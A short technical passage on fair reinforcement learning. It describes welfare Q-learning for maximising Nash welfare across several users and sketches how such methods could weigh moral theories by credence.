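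Welfare Q-learning stores a vector of expected future rewards for each action and keeps a running total of what each user has received. It adds the two and picks the action whose sum gives the highest welfare. A household's shopping assistant, for instance, would take into account whose favourite dessert it bought last week. In two simulated environments, the algorithm achieved substantially higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum, the best random mixture of single-user policies, and a version that did not use the running totals.

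*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies how much an agent loses while it learns to maximise Nash welfare. Even the lower bound on that loss grows exponentially with the number of parties, although some of the growth is probably because multiplying more totals gives larger numbers.

To adapt these methods to moral theories, a designer could train one policy for each theory and record its score under every theory. Averaging each theory's scores across the policies, weighted by credence, would give the random-draw disagreement point. The agent would then look for the policy that maximizes the product of the theories' gains over that point, with each gain raised to the power of the theory's credence. Changing the credences would change both the exponents and the disagreement point, so the agent would have to retrain unless, like Variance-SARSA, it had learned with the credences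 as an input.
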